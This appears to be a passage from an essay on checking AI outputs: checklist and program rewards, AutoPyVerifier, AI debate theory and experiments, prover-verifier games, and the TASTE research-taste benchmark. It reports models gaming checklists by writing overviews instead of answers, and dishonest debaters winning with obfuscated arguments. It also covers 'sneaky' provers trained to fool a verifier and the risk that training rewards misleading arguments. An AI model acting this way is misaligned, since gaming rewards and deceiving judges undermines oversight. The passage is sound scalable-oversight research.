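Most of the improvement came from splitting up the request. The judge helped only when it scored answers one question at a time instead of as a whole. Adding programs gained another 1.5 points, but the reason is unclear. The programs test format, such as punctuation or a required keyword, yet adding them lowered the format score and raised the content score. When training started from a version of the model that had not already been trained to follow instructions, adding programs lowered the overall score from 55.3% to 51.7%.

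A model still did nearly all of the judging. The judge model scored every question, and its score counted for half even when the question also had a program. According to the instructions for writing programs, the safest course is to leave a question to the judge 95% of the time. If exactly 95% of questions were left to the judge and all questions had equal weight, the programs would determine only 2.5% of the total score. Models also wrote the checklists, the weights and the programs.

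The instructions forbid approximate tests, but some still appeared. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one question was whether the text was in Spanish. The program gave full marks to a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments, which the judge scored zero.

In early experiments with the checklists, models learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, apparently because an overview could satisfy the checklist questions. The researchers therefore added one requirement to every checklist, that the response as a whole address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone. No simple program can test whether a response meets this requirement.

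A reward model like GopherCite's raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, from 33.5% to 44.8%, while checklists raised it to 36.2%. But the same reward model lowered scores on FollowBench and IFEval, another test of following precise instructions.

### Checks learned from examples

Instead of starting from a request, one can start from answers already marked right or wrong and look for programs that tell them apart. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, automate this search:

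1. A language model reads some marked answers and writes several small sets of Python functions. Each function tests one property, and an answer normally has to pass all of the important ones.
2. A program runs each set on all the marked answers and scores it.
3. The model examines a promising set's mistakes, both wrong answers it accepted and right answers it rejected, and writes up to three revised sets.
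4. After 20 rounds of revision, the system keeps the set with the best score, preferring a smaller set if there is a tie.

The final sets had one to six functions. The table shows the best result on each of four benchmarks. The search used answers from GPT-4.1, and the last column shows how the same functions did on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to the same problems.

| Benchmark | First set | After the search | On the other model's answers |
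|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (using software tools) | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The score is F1, which penalises both false acceptances and false rejections. The figures are consistent with an average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. If so, a program that rejected every AIME answer would score 38.8, the same as the first set. The search therefore helped a great deal, but the middle column overstates the gain because the same marked answers guided the search. Results also depended on the model doing the search. On LiveCodeBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 never improved on its first set, which scored 37.8.

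Benchmarks differ greatly in how much judgement they leave to a model. IFBench includes instructions such as using an exact number of words or putting a keyword in a certain sentence, and its functions check these by searching the text. The functions identify each instruction by its wording, such as "between 100 and 150 words", so they may miss the same instruction if it is phrased differently.

For the other benchmarks, a language model first reads the problem and the answer and fills in a list of fields for the functions to use. The best set of functions for AIME compares the final answer with a field called `reference_answer`, and rejects the answer if this field is empty. If the field holds the official answer, the functions only work on problems whose answers are already known. If the language model worked out the reference answer itself, it did the hard part, and Python compared two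 numbers. The score of 80.1 suggests that the model worked it out, because official answers should have given a nearly perfect score.

Some of the functions check for signs of trouble in a solution instead of checking whether it is correct. The AIME set rejects any solution that contains the word "try" 12 or more times, and a function for LiveCodeBench looks for comments such as "maybe" or "that's too slow". These signs can be informative as long as no model is being trained to avoid them. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest using such functions as training rewards, but a model could then learn to leave out the words without solving more problems, just as models learn to exploit weak tests of code.

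GPT-4.1 also did better when it could run the functions on a draft before answering. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench and from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME, or four more problems out of 60. The gain was larger on IFBench, where ordinary code could test the requirement itself.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, and the checker has time to carry out only a few of them. It can still find out who is right:

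1. Each system states all the values that the calculation has in memory after step 500,000.
2. If their statements differ, the dispute lies in the first half, because they agreed on the starting values. If the statements match, it lies in the second half.
3. The systems do the same with the disputed half, then with the disputed quarter, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.
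4. The systems agree on the values before this step but not on the values after it. The checker carries out the step and sees which system is wrong.

A system that always states the true values will win, because the other system must go from a true value to a false one at some step, and the halving leads to such a step.

Checking only the disputed step of a calculation has an advantage over a checklist, which needs a verdict on every item. If a judge is right about each of ten items 95% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. In the disputed calculation, the checker has to get only one step right. But if both systems give the same wrong result, there is no dispute, so the error is not checked.

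Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that can do things people can't. In their theory, an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). "Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater need little computation. The honest debater does only somewhat more work than the calculation itself requires, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power.

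Some of the steps can be questions for a person. Suppose a health agency has 1,000 trials of a drug, and its written procedure is to ask an expert whether each trial was sound, discard the unsound ones and average the results of the others. The debaters predict what the expert would say about each trial. If they disagree about the final average, the halving narrows the dispute to either a step of arithmetic or a single trial, which is the only one the expert has to read.

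The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Somebody can write down a procedure that would give the right answer, even if people would need years to carry it out.
- The honest debater can carry out the procedure, including predicting the human judgements in it.
- If those judgements vary from one occasion to the next, the final answer doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. The more it does, the more often the judge must repeat a question.
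- At least one debater is honest. Training is supposed to bring this about by rewarding whoever wins, since honesty is a winning strategy.

The second assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't find its factors. The honest opponent therefore knows that at least one of the claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. It would have to pick the correct half about a thousand times in a row, so the debate will almost certainly end at a number that is not a factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

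In this case, the judge could run the primality test. But a long argument about economics or medicine can also contain a mistake that neither side can locate, and there may be no comparable test for it. Researchers call this kind of argument an *obfuscated argument*.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different kind of debate, in which one system divides a claim into parts and the other estimates the probability that each part is true. The second system can therefore express doubt without finding the mistake. This works only if the conclusion doesn't depend on very small differences in those probabilities. If the second system knows that one of a thousand parts is false, but not which one, it could give each part a 99.9% chance of being true. The conclusion then depends on the difference between 99.9% and 100%, which the assumption rules out. An honest first system would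 need an argument that is less sensitive to such small differences, and there may not be one.

### Debates with checked quotes

Experiments with language models have mostly used short debates in ordinary prose. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used two-choice questions about stories. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers, and a judge who had not read it chose between them. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quote that matched the text word for word.

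Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. When the judge was a language model, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. These models are now old, but the design is still a good example of what a simple program can add, because the judge could rely on the marked quotes without trusting either debater.

The opponent can also point out when a quote leaves out an exception, which the verbatim check can't detect. If one debater quoted the Canadian ban on property purchases by non-Canadians, the other could quote the exemption for embassies, and the program would confirm that both quotes are verbatim. The judge would still have to decide what the two passages mean together, without a program to check that decision.

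In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with other methods on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped language-model judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone. Checked quotes may therefore explain part of Khan and colleagues' success, because they give the judge reliable pieces of a text it hasn't seen. They can't be used for a mathematical argument, which has no source to quote from.

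A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies of debate count only correct verdicts. If accuracy falls as questions get harder, the judges may be more confused, or the debaters may have learned that misleading arguments work. Counting verdicts doesn't show which happened. The second possibility is much worse, because training would then reward dishonesty.

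Recchia and colleagues assembled solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on where the faulty ones go wrong. One of their tests uses only arguments that are right about whether a program works but wrong about its faults. The model has to explain what is wrong with the argument and gets no credit for just agreeing with its verdict. The eight models they tested varied widely in how well they found the real errors. The researchers scored the explanations with another language model, which compared each one with an expert's notes.

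### Training answers to be easy to check

A *prover-verifier game* trains a model to write so that a weaker judge can follow its work, whereas a debate leaves the original answer unchanged. Anil and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). The verifier in these games is a small language model, not a simple program.

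The large model plays two roles, and in both it earns a reward for solutions that convince the small model. The solutions must be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrain the small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including the new sneaky ones, and start another round.

Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier to check. People given little time also judged these solutions more accurately, although no person had taken part in the training. Training only for correct answers made the solutions harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

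The model trained to be easy to check solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Readable working adds little if a program can compare each answer with an answer key. But when a person has to approve an answer that has no key, a slightly weaker model whose mistakes are visible may be the better choice.

The training needed an answer key so that the researchers could reward correct solutions. They hoped that clear writing would carry over to problems without a key. Writing that was clear to the small model also helped human readers, but both were judging the same kind of arithmetic.

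### A choice with no known division

These methods all need someone who knows the parts of a task, or who can at least recognise a good answer. Choosing a research project is much harder to divide into parts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models could make such choices in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well in tests fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

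At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals written for the same question, researchers from the other pair shared that preference only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still felt strongly about after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and other researchers score the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time.

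The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would often score between 40% and 60%, and all the other models scored in that range. If 19 models, the number in the main comparison, guessed independently, the chance that at least one would reach about 60% would be better than one in three. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, with a similar rise when it scored one proposal at a time.

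Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Splitting the choice into separate scores for each proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success, then combining them, isn't enough, and recordings of the researchers' discussions suggest why. About 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know of earlier work. Separate checks could help with both. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, which nobody could settle without doing the research. In a further 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently or disagreed about how to combine them, so even perfect scores for each would not have settled which proposal was better.

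Criteria helped the models somewhat. Fable 5 scored 46% without the scoring guide the researchers used and 60% with it. But models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite the guide's instructions not to focus on this. It is one of the easier things to check about a proposal, and relying on it led to wrong choices. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as the overall 60%, the model was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing.

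The researchers could be wrong about which project would succeed, so a model could disagree with them and be right. They had about six minutes for each proposal before the discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this sort of set-up allowed a considered opinion. The only direct test would be to carry out the projects. Baig and colleagues based their proposals on human-written ones, which were for four months' work by one or two people with up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that rate, testing all 50 proposals in the benchmark could cost $3 million in computing alone.

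Models do far better once somebody has chosen a problem and a way to measure success. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, which another AI system carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing, although the estimate is imprecise. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that AI systems could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery.

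These two studies differ from *TASTE* in feedback as well as in the choice of problems. Their models could learn from results as they worked, while a model comparing two proposals has no results to learn from. It might choose better if it could first run a small pilot study of each, but someone would still have to decide what the pilots should measure.
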